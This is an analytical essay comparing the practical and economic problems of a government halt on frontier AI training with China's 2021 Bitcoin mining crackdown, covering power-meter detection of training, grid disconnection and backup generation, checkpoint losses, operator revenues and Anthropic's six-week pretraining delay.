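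The beat is not perfectly steady, because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divide five minutes of meter readings into short overlapping slices and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice. They then look for the path through the slices that has the highest score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × (Σ*L* − Σ|Δ*k*|)

Here *N* is the number of slices, *L* is the strength of the chosen frequency relative to the typical level in its slice (on a logarithmic scale), and Δ*k* is the number of frequency steps the path jumps between one slice and the next. Random noise always has a peak in each slice, but the peak's frequency jumps around, so a path that follows it is penalized. The rhythm of a real training run drifts slowly, so a path can follow it and keep a high score.

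The method was tested on simulated data centres whose main job was either training or inference, with a few smaller training jobs in the background. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The meter needs only two readings a second.

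A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the evidence from many periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

In simulations where operators tried to disguise their training, most disguises failed. The most effective one escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

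These results are promising, but they come from a simulated data centre, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real one. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real data. Some innocent work could also have a regular beat, including large batches of inference that start together. A reinforcement-learning run that uses most of its chips to generate attempts might have a weaker beat than the training they simulated.

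The method needs a meter at a site officials already know about, so it can't find hidden sites. It would be most useful if a government wanted to stop training at known frontier sites but let them keep serving users. If the order were to switch everything off, inspectors wouldn't need to distinguish training from serving users.

### What could stay hidden?

Chip records put a rough limit on how much could be hidden. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures had no named owner, including 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million held by a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit isn't very reassuring, since a million modern chips could fill one of the largest sites in the world, but gathering them all in one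 place without anyone noticing would be very hard. The records are also incomplete, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

Deliberate hiding makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest adding inspections, supplier records and public sources such as social media posts, though they expect these to work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security. A hidden site still needs builders, suppliers and skilled staff, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include spies, whistleblowers and interviews among their methods. These sources are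 least dependable for small sites, which employ few people.

Hidden mining still shows up in the hash rate of the whole network, as the drop and recovery in mining did in 2021. AI training produces no such public total, and its heaviest data traffic stays inside the building. A government could close every AI site it knew about and have no comparable way to measure how much training continued.

Small or well-hidden AI sites are therefore no easier to find than illegal mining farms, and probably harder. They are also more important to find, since a single one could break a halt.

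## Does cutting the electricity stop an AI data centre?

Cutting the electricity supply stops a mining farm, but it may not stop an AI data centre, which may have batteries, diesel generators or gas turbines to switch to. Officials who have found a site still need to know where its power comes from and who can shut that power off.

### Who holds the switch?

The utility usually owns the lines that lead to a large site and can cut off the site's power by opening circuit breakers at a substation. A grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, can instruct the utility to do so. The site's owner controls everything inside the fence, including the breakers for each building, the backup equipment and the software that assigns work to the chips. Sichuan's crackdown on miners used the electricity companies' control over supply.

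In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas set out how an AI data centre would be disconnected when it approved a 260-megawatt site that will share a grid connection with a wind farm. The data centre must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes if ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, orders it to in an emergency. Utility Dive reports that the order also provides for opening a breaker if necessary. The owner therefore gets the first chance to reduce the load in an orderly way, with the breaker as a backup.

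### What happens when the breaker opens?

Cutting the electricity to a mining farm with no backup shuts down the machines. At a data centre, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately switches the computers to batteries, which only need to last until a generator starts. Some UPS units serve 2–5 megawatts each, while others sit among the computers and serve 3–4 kilowatts. Another design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

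Two accidents in Virginia have tested these systems on a large scale. The first was on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, investigated. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, automatic equipment disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it. This caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. The load came from 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

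The data centres' own controls had moved that load to backup power, and no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. Some of these controls count voltage dips and typically switch the site to backup after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

A larger accident followed on 22 July 2026, when part of another 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from an overheated joint. Total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, roughly three times the IT power of Colossus 2, on the grid that PJM operates across all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The data centres moved back to the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings published with Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

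Neither account separates AI training from other work, so these accidents don't show how a training run would be affected. But they show that thousands of megawatts of data centres can disconnect from the grid without anyone shutting them down. A utility's meter reads zero whether a site has stopped computing or switched to its own generators. Officials would need other evidence that the work had ended, such as generators that are off or a building that has cooled down.

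Most miners have little reason to buy backup power, since an hour without electricity costs them only an hour's income. Utility Dive reports that the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group responding to proposed Texas rules, estimated that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and called them uneconomic for most operations. At that price, batteries for Colossus 2's computers would cost about $2 billion. But its chips would be worth about $15 billion even at an assumed $10,000 per H100-equivalent, so its owner has much more reason to pay for backup.

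The United States has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to a Department of Energy estimate quoted in Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That figure isn't limited to AI sites, but it is more than twice the IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

Most backup generators run on diesel and stop when it runs out. A government could therefore outlast them if it also stopped fuel deliveries.

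### Which AI sites make their own power?

Gas turbines are harder to outlast, because a pipeline can feed them indefinitely. A large set of them is under construction in Armstrong County, Texas, at the site of the data centre that shares a connection with a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) reports that the wider site will have 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no connection to the public grid. The wind farm's connection serves two data centres with a combined load of about 525 megawatts. ERCOT could disconnect both without affecting whatever the turbines supply.

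The gas turbines that aerial photographs revealed at xAI's Memphis site are another example. To stop a site like these, officials would have to cut the grid supply and also shut down the turbines, either by having the pipeline company cut off the gas or by getting someone inside to turn them off.

Other AI sites can't run at full load without the grid. The Armstrong County data centre seems to have been planned that way, at least at first. Its developer, Crusoe, objected that a shutdown within 30 minutes could damage hardware and lose data. This would matter much less if the whole site could switch to its own supply. The commission rejected the objection, reasoning that the company had accepted such risks in return for a faster connection.

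The ruling may encourage developers to build more backup. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that a site of this type now essentially needs enough backup to run off the grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an "untested assumption". White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-lasting batteries and sites with no grid connection. If they are right, the more often grid operators cut off AI sites in emergencies, the less useful the grid connection will become for halting training.

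Developers also have a legal reason to leave the grid, because an agency that regulates the grid has a weaker claim to authority over a customer who doesn't use it. When Texas drew up its rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant, the data-centre company EdgeConneX argued that a site with no grid connection should not count as "interconnecting" under the law (Texas Register, 2026).

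### Why ramp down a gigawatt site?

Power stations must always generate as much electricity as customers are using. When a large load suddenly disappears, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators respond by reducing generation and switching off equipment that supports the voltage. Power Magazine points out that some generators may already be at their minimum output, so they can't reduce it further.

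The Virginia accidents give a sense of scale:

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | about 1,500 megawatts | about 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return to the grid | hours for most of the load | within 30 minutes |

Grid operators coped with both accidents. In 2026 PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, within the 30 allowed by NERC's standard. Suddenly cutting power to a single gigawatt site on a grid of that size would probably be manageable, because it would remove less load than either accident did.

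One drop in demand can dangerously cause another. In 2026, the first data centres to disconnect from the grid removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power. Wharton's material also records that one data centre fed electricity back into the broken line. A site with its own generators can supply power as well as use it, so utility workers can't assume that a line is dead because they have disconnected their end.

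Texas has a smaller grid, and ERCOT has counted 28 times since the start of 2023 when computing loads of at least 100 megawatts, including some mines, dropped off after a disturbance. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* describes cryptocurrency facilities that sharply cut their consumption after faults, although operators had expected them to stay connected. ERCOT warns that such drops could lead to cascading outages as more large sites connect.

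Halting the whole field would pose this problem on a larger scale. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, more than five times the load that left PJM's grid in 2026. They are spread over several countries and many grids, but a government that cut power to all its own sites at once could still cause blackouts for other customers.

A controlled reduction avoids most of the risk. If Colossus 2 reduced its 1,246 megawatts of IT power evenly over 30 minutes, demand on the grid would fall by about 42 megawatts a minute, and operators could reduce generation to match. Officials could also shut down sites one after another.

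The drawback of a ramp is that it warns the owner. A defiant owner can use the half hour to start the generators instead of shutting down safely.

The rules for such reductions are still being written. After the 2024 accident, NERC advised operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may connect or reconnect, because a sudden return can also upset the grid. In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asked grid planners to collect each site's maximum rate of reduction in megawatts per minute and details of its on-site generation. It also asked operators to set up direct communication with large computing sites so that operators can instruct them in an emergency.

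NERC issued the alert because it found that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites. The alert carries no penalties, but in July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by 31 December. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) schedules board approval for December. Requirements for data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips should follow in 2027.

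### What were the existing powers designed to do?

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), the state's main law on the subject, treats miners and AI developers alike because it classifies customers mainly by how much electricity they use. The standard threshold is 75 megawatts at one site. The law requires utilities to have a procedure, including any necessary equipment, for cutting off customers on high-voltage lines when a grid shortage forces operators to impose power cuts. This requirement applies only to customers who connected after 2025, and it exempts critical industrial users and gas facilities.

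The law also requires large customers covered by the new connection standards to tell the utility what backup generators they have. If those generators can supply at least half of the site's demand, ERCOT can have the utility order the customer to "either deploy" them "or curtail load", but only after using almost all the other tools available to it. An AI developer with enough generators can therefore obey the order without shutting down any chips.

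The law's purpose explains why it offers this choice. The Texas Legislature's official analysis lists its purposes as protecting the grid and sparing households from outages by making large users share the power cuts. The law also directs the commission to support business development, and in September 2026 the commission softened its proposed standards for connecting large customers, dropping a non-refundable fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

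The US Department of Energy's emergency orders of 2026 go even further in keeping computers running. The department issued them under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary direct the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. It issued the first for Texas on 24 January and another for PJM two days later, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). A similar order covered Duke Energy's territory.

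In May, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve during a hot spell and asked for another order. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed PJM to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other users, or during such cuts. PJM said in its request that the aim was for data centres to use their own power "rather than grid power". The order lasted three days and exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical facilities. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reports a further order for a heat wave in July.

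These orders could cover a mine only if it had generators to run. At an AI site, the orders can free up electricity for households while the chips keep working.

| Power | What officials can require | Must computing stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 6, power cuts | New large customers accept disconnection when the grid runs short | Only if the site has no other supply |
| Senate Bill 6, backup power | The customer runs its generators or reduces its load | No, if the generators can carry the load |
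| Texas order of July 2026 | The wind-farm data centre leaves the grid within 30 minutes | Only if the site has no other supply |
| Energy Department orders | The customer runs its backup generators | No |

All four powers were designed to protect the grid, not to stop computing, and they end when the emergency does. Separate Texas rules, approved in July 2026, come closer to an open-ended shutdown. They require data centres and mines to stay connected through brief disturbances, and ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk until the owner shows that it complies. Even then, the owner only has to correct an electrical fault. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the commission had no authority to impose such requirements on customers. A challenge to a halt on AI training would have a much stronger basis.

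A government that wanted to halt training could still use much of what these rules put in place, including the switching equipment, the contacts at each site and the records of backup generators. It would need separate legal authority to do so, and further powers over fuel and generators.

### Can officials stop training and leave inference running?

Closing an AI site can cut off businesses and members of the public who rely on models running there, whereas closing a mining farm has little effect on Bitcoin's users because other miners continue to add blocks. The same buildings may also host ordinary cloud services. Dominion Energy, the utility involved in the 2026 accident, estimates that data centres in two parts of northern Virginia process 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if that estimate is much too high, a power cut across the area would disrupt many services unrelated to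 AI.

A utility can't cut power to AI training alone, because it supplies electricity to the whole site and doesn't control what each chip does. NERC's May alert asks grid planners to record what each site is for, including the percentages used for AI training, inference and mining. It also recommends a new review when an owner converts a site, for example from mining to AI training. These records would give officials a useful starting point, but the information comes from the owner, who can reassign general-purpose chips through software.

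Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capabilities that a government may need. Shutting down a whole data centre is the easy case. They call it relatively straightforward technically, as long as the AI system runs only in data centres. A selective stop requires more detailed control, and there are several ways to get it:

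- **Stop the training jobs.** The operator can do this through software within minutes, but outsiders then have to trust the operator or check its work.
- **Cut power to particular halls.** Someone on site can open the breakers that supply the training chips. This works well only if training and inference use separate halls, and if the operator can't move the training to chips that still have power.
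- **Slow the links between chips.** Training depends on fast links far more than inference does, so limiting the network could block large training runs and leave much of the inference working.
- **Use chips that can't train efficiently.** Barnett and colleagues include inference-only hardware among their proposals, but judge that it still needs significant development.

Data-centre controls, such as off switches and network limits, have been rated as technically ready. Controls built into the chips are much further off, with important details still undefined. Someone still has to install the data-centre controls at each site and prevent the owner from undoing them.

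Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference, because an inspector who leaves every inference hall running may leave part of a training run in place. Measuring how a site's power use varies over time could help detect continued training, but inspectors would also need to know where the remaining chips send their output.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors have continuous access to the chips. The inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to help check what the chips are doing. They would have any hardware they couldn't verify switched off and keep checking that it stayed off. As a last resort, an operator could still cut power to a whole site from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to adopt such a system if permitted work can continue.

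All of this requires either a cooperative owner or inspectors already inside. If a government has neither, it can only shut down the whole site, including its generators, and accept the loss of every service running there.

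## What does an interruption destroy, and what does it cost?

Suppose officials cut off a site's grid and backup power. A miner and a developer with a recent checkpoint can both resume when power returns, so the bigger difference between them is the cost of downtime. At current prices, that cost is about fifty times higher for AI chips than for mining machines using the same amount of electricity.

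### Why does a stopped miner lose only time?

Mining is what mathematicians call memoryless. Every guess has the same tiny chance of winning, so if a miner wins λ blocks an hour on average, the chance of waiting longer than *t* hours for the next one is e^(−λ*t*). For a miner who has already waited *u* hours without success, the chance of waiting another *t* hours is

e^(−λ(*u* + *t*)) ÷ e^(−λ*u*) = e^(−λ*t*)

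The *u* cancels out, so the hours already spent make no difference.

A miner with a thousandth of Bitcoin's hash rate wins a block about once a week. Suppose this miner has gone six days without a win when the power fails. The expected wait after the restart is a week, the same as it would have been without the power cut. The miner loses only the rewards missed while offline, an average of 0.45 bitcoin a day.

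### How much training does a sudden cut erase?

An interrupted training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, so the loss depends on how often the developer saves. Saving more often reduces the work the developer has to repeat after a breakdown, but each save takes time.

Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work once in every *M*. The total fraction wasted is

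*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule

*T* = √(2*CM*)

Meta's Llama 3 run, an older example from 2024, failed about once every three hours, which is a realistic value for *M*. If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. A power cut at a random moment then erases nine to ten minutes of training on average.

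Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts that can break. If a 100,000-chip cluster had the same failure rate per chip as Meta's 16,384-chip cluster, it would have a failure about every half hour. The table applies the rule to both sizes, assuming each save pauses training for either one minute or five seconds.

| Chips | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Average loss in a sudden cut |
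|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 5 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 7.7 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

So the larger run loses less training time to a sudden cut, because its developer has had to prepare for constant breakdowns and the same preparations limit the loss when a government stops the run. Developers also have good reason to make saving faster. With one-minute saves, the run on 100,000 chips would waste about a quarter of its time on saving and repeated work. Recovery systems such as *PHOENIX* aim to reduce that waste.

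When a single server fails, a recovery system can use the parts of the model that the other servers still hold in memory. A power cut to the whole site erases that memory, so the developer has to go back to the last copy on disk. But even a developer who writes to disk only once an hour loses just half an hour of training on average.

Any warning reduces the loss further. If saving takes a minute, batteries that last a few minutes are enough for a final checkpoint. The 30 minutes that Texas allows the data centre in Armstrong County would be more than enough. Crusoe's objection that a fast shutdown could lose data therefore looks weak for training, though this doesn't address its concern about damaged hardware.

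Restarting a training run will often take longer than repeating the work lost since the last checkpoint. Staff have to bring back the cooling, the network and the storage, replace whatever broke and load the checkpoint onto every chip. Even if this took a full day, it would add only about 1% to the length of a three-month run.

To stop a training run, a government would therefore have to keep the power off, because even repeated brief cuts would slow the run only slightly. If officials cut the power once a day and each restart took an hour, a run with the 19-minute checkpoint interval would lose about 70 minutes a day, or 5% of its time.

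### What would it take to end a run?

Ending a run for good requires control of the checkpoint, which is a surprisingly small object. A common way of training stores 14 bytes for each of the model's weights: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy and four for each of two running averages. A model with a trillion weights then has a checkpoint of

10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

One large hard drive can hold that. The working copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes. A developer who had only this copy could continue training, though less smoothly at first because the running averages would have to build up again.

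Officials would have to find every copy of the model, including any the developer had already sent to another site. They could order the developer to delete them all or hand them over for safekeeping. Safekeeping is easier to reverse if the halt turns out to be a mistake, so a developer might resist it less. Neither order is easy to check, because nobody can prove that no further copy exists. Closing a cryptocurrency mine is simpler. When Thai investigators seized thousands of mining machines, the machines stopped mining, and the owners had no file that could replace them.

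A power cut destroys far less than losing the checkpoint would. An index of actual transactions put the rent of an H100 chip at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At that price, renting 100,000 chips costs about $592 million for three months and about $46,000 for ten minutes. Near the end of such a three-month run, losing every copy of the checkpoint would cost the developer nearly 13,000 times as much as losing ten minutes of work.

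Even then, the developer would keep the training data, the code and the knowledge of which settings worked. A second attempt would have to repeat the computation but not most of the research.

A checkpoint loses value with age. If a halt lasts a year and researchers find better methods in the meantime, the developer may prefer to start a new model. The halt will then have ended the old run without anyone deleting a file, but a government that wanted to prevent a more capable model will have gained little from this.

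### What does each industry earn from a megawatt-hour?

Miners measure their income by the hashprice, the expected daily revenue from one petahash per second (a thousand trillion guesses a second). It had fallen to $19.04 on 6 December 2026, according to Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. How much electricity a miner needs to earn that depends on the machines, whose efficiency miners state in joules per terahash, or joules per trillion guesses. With a hashprice of *H* dollars and an efficiency of *e*,

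revenue per megawatt-hour = *H* ÷ (0.024 × *e*)

At 20 joules per terahash, a realistic efficiency for a large company, this comes to about $40. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces November 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025) gives an average of 20.5 for the firm's machines.

Mining income has fallen steeply. In November 2025 the average hashprice was $39.82 (Hashrate Index, *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, 2025), which would have earned the same machines $83 per megawatt-hour. In March 2026 it was $31.27 (Hashrate Index, *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, 2026), or about $65 per megawatt-hour.

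If an H100 AI chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a megawatt-hour runs 714 chips for an hour. At $2.74 per chip-hour, they earn about $1,960, or 49 times as much as the mining machines earn from the same amount of electricity.

Other measures of rent give a somewhat higher figure. The median advertised price in the same week of October was $3.53 an hour, or about $2,520 per megawatt-hour. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, reports that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September, up 22% in a month. A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, cost $6.75. Even if a B200 used twice as much power as an H100, it would earn slightly more per megawatt-hour.

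The 1.4-kilowatt figure is probably too high for the newest sites. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, or 1.1 kilowatts if we add cooling and other equipment in the same proportion as across the whole database. If all of Colossus 2's computing power earned $2.74 per H100-equivalent per hour, the site would take in about $97 million a day. Mining machines using the same IT power would take in about $1.2 million a day. Rents would surely fall if a site that large came onto the market all at once, but they would have to fall by about 99% to close the gap.

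The decision to switch off depends on the income left after paying for electricity, because the owner has already bought the machines and gets nothing back by idling them. Belov compares two Bitmain mining machines at a power price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, or $50 per megawatt-hour. The table converts his figures and adds the H100.

| Machine | Revenue per megawatt-hour | Left after electricity |
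|---|---|---|
| Antminer S19K Pro (older) | $34 | −$16 |
| Antminer S21 XP (newer) | $59 | $9 |
| H100 at $2.74 an hour | $1,957 | $1,907 |

By this measure, an H100's owner loses more than 200 times as much by turning it off as the better mining machine's owner does, and the older mining machine's owner saves money by turning it off.

These prices come from a very bad time for miners, and China's miners had much more to lose in 2021. The reward was then 6.25 bitcoin per block, and the whole network made about 120 quintillion guesses a second. If we assume a bitcoin price of $35,000 and machines that used 50 joules per terahash, miners earned about $220 per megawatt-hour. That is more than five times what they earn now, but about a ninth of what the H100s earn. Comparisons with the Chinese ban should probably use this smaller gap.

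Some miners have drawn their own conclusions from these prices. Riot, a US mining company, has agreed to lease 910 megawatts of capacity in Corsicana, Texas, to an unnamed frontier AI developer for 15 years, according to the Taiwanese report 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). The rent will average about $1.8 billion a year:

$1.8 billion ÷ (910 megawatts × 8,760 hours) ≈ $226 per megawatt-hour

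Riot will therefore receive more than five times a miner's current revenue for providing only the site and its power connection, and the tenant will bear most of the running costs. The tenant owes rent on the full 910 megawatts, however much of it the tenant uses. Once all the capacity is in service, which Riot plans for 2028, the tenant would owe nearly $5 million a day even if its chips were idle.

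### Why do miners accept payment to switch off?

A miner makes more money by switching off whenever the payment for doing so exceeds its income after electricity costs. At the prices above, $9 per megawatt-hour would be enough for the newer Bitmain machine. Grid operators often need to reduce demand on hot afternoons or cold mornings, and paying a miner to stop can be cheaper than finding more generation. The miner can turn off any number of machines at almost any moment, and loses only the income those machines would have earned while off.

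Some companies earn substantial income from cutting their power use. Riot takes part in such schemes run by ERCOT and by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. In the third quarter of 2025 it earned $31 million in power credits, which lowered its net power cost to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025). According to 品傳媒, a year later Riot received $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use and $116 million in mining revenue. Its net profit for that quarter was $4 million, so it would have made a loss without the credits.

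Miners also switch off without being paid to when the hashprice drops too low. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) describes operators scaling back their machines after an earlier record low. Belov cites a forecast that the next adjustment would cut the puzzle's difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise the remaining miners' income per guess by about 7%.

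An AI operator has much less reason to accept such an offer. At the rents above, the payment would have to exceed about $1,900 per megawatt-hour. Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour amounts to less than 3% of an H100's rent, so saving it hardly helps. Switching off part of a cluster during training is also awkward because the chips work in step, so the whole run may have to stop while engineers rearrange it.

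The Armstrong County data centre is a useful counterexample, since Crusoe went ahead with a connection that ERCOT can cut in an emergency. This makes sense if we compare the value of an early start with the cost of occasional interruptions. Suppose that all 260 megawatts supply H100s at the rents above, and that emergencies shut the site down for 100 hours a year:

260 × 100 × $1,907 ≈ $50 million a year

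Getting connected one month sooner would be worth about $362 million, enough to pay for more than seven years of these interruptions. AI operators may therefore agree to be flexible in return for an earlier connection. Those with enough backup power can also keep computing through the emergency.

None of these bargains comes close to a halt, which has no fixed end. Keeping a gigawatt of the newer mining machines switched off for a year would cost their owners about $77 million at current prices, compared with $16.7 billion for a gigawatt of H100s. A government need not compensate anyone, but the loss roughly indicates how much owners could spend on lawyers, lobbyists or generators and still come out ahead, and how large a fine for defying the order would have to be to deter them.

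### What does a delay cost in a race?

Rental prices don't include what a developer loses when rivals keep training. After a six-week interruption, a miner still has the same machines and competes on almost the same terms, while an AI developer may find that a competitor has released a better model and taken some of its customers.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, imposed such a delay on itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

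Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

Investors didn't seem to expect a six-week delay to be ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, though, especially since the company had been public for less than two weeks.

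The computing time may not have cost much either. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would forgo about $276 million in rent, but a developer can use the chips for something else. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training other models and would spend the time post-training them, which it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, which would be odd if the delay were only for show.

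The effect on overall AI progress is probably far smaller than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the 42 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but there is a plausible reason for the low number. Research continues during the delay, since Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, and the big run can use what they learn when it starts.

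This estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, which involves a lot of guesswork. Lifland also favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Both figures can be right, because six weeks can matter a great deal to one company's lead but hardly affect when somebody builds a dangerous model.

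The same forecasters expect a larger effect from a shorter delay of another kind. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates, with wide uncertainty, for waiting periods that apply throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
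|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than postponing one training run, because it applies again with every new model and keeps the best available AI out of the research. Postponing one run doesn't affect that research. A government that shut down a developer's largest cluster but let its smaller experiments continue could therefore cost the developer many millions of dollars a day and still gain very little time.

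## Could the work continue elsewhere, and would a partial stop be enough?

Even if a government keeps a site shut down, the same work may continue elsewhere. Bitcoin's rules ensure that closing the mines in one country hardly affects the supply of new coins. AI training has no such rule, but a developer can move a training run abroad much faster than a miner can ship machines.

### Why did Bitcoin's output recover so quickly?

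Bitcoin's users don't care who adds the next block, so any mining machine can replace any other. When many machines stop at once, blocks arrive more slowly until the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty. It does this every 2,016 blocks, according to *Block Chain*, a guide for Bitcoin developers. Those blocks should take 1,209,600 seconds, or two weeks, and the software corrects for any difference:

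new difficulty = old difficulty × 1,209,600 ÷ actual time in seconds

China's crackdown led to the largest cut in difficulty in Bitcoin's history. The network's hash rate peaked at about 180 quintillion guesses a second in mid-May 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps*. Between 13 June and early July, the weekly average fell from 136 to 85 quintillion and the average block took 13.9 minutes, according to Copeland's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*. Under the rule, the new difficulty is 10 ÷ 13.9, or 72%, of the old one, so on 3 July the software cut it by 27.9%.

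Smaller cuts in mining difficulty had come on 29 May and 13 June. A fourth cut followed in mid-July, by which time the hash rate had stabilised, according to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021). The two adjustment periods between 29 May and 3 July took 35 days instead of the intended 28, so the ban put the supply of new bitcoin a week or two behind schedule. After that, coins appeared at the normal rate again, although the network was making only about half as many guesses as in mid-May.

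The hash rate itself took about six months to recover:

| Date | Quintillion guesses a second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | about 180 | CoinDesk |
| 27 June 2021 | 57 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| 21 December 2021 | 194 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| February 2022 | 248 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |

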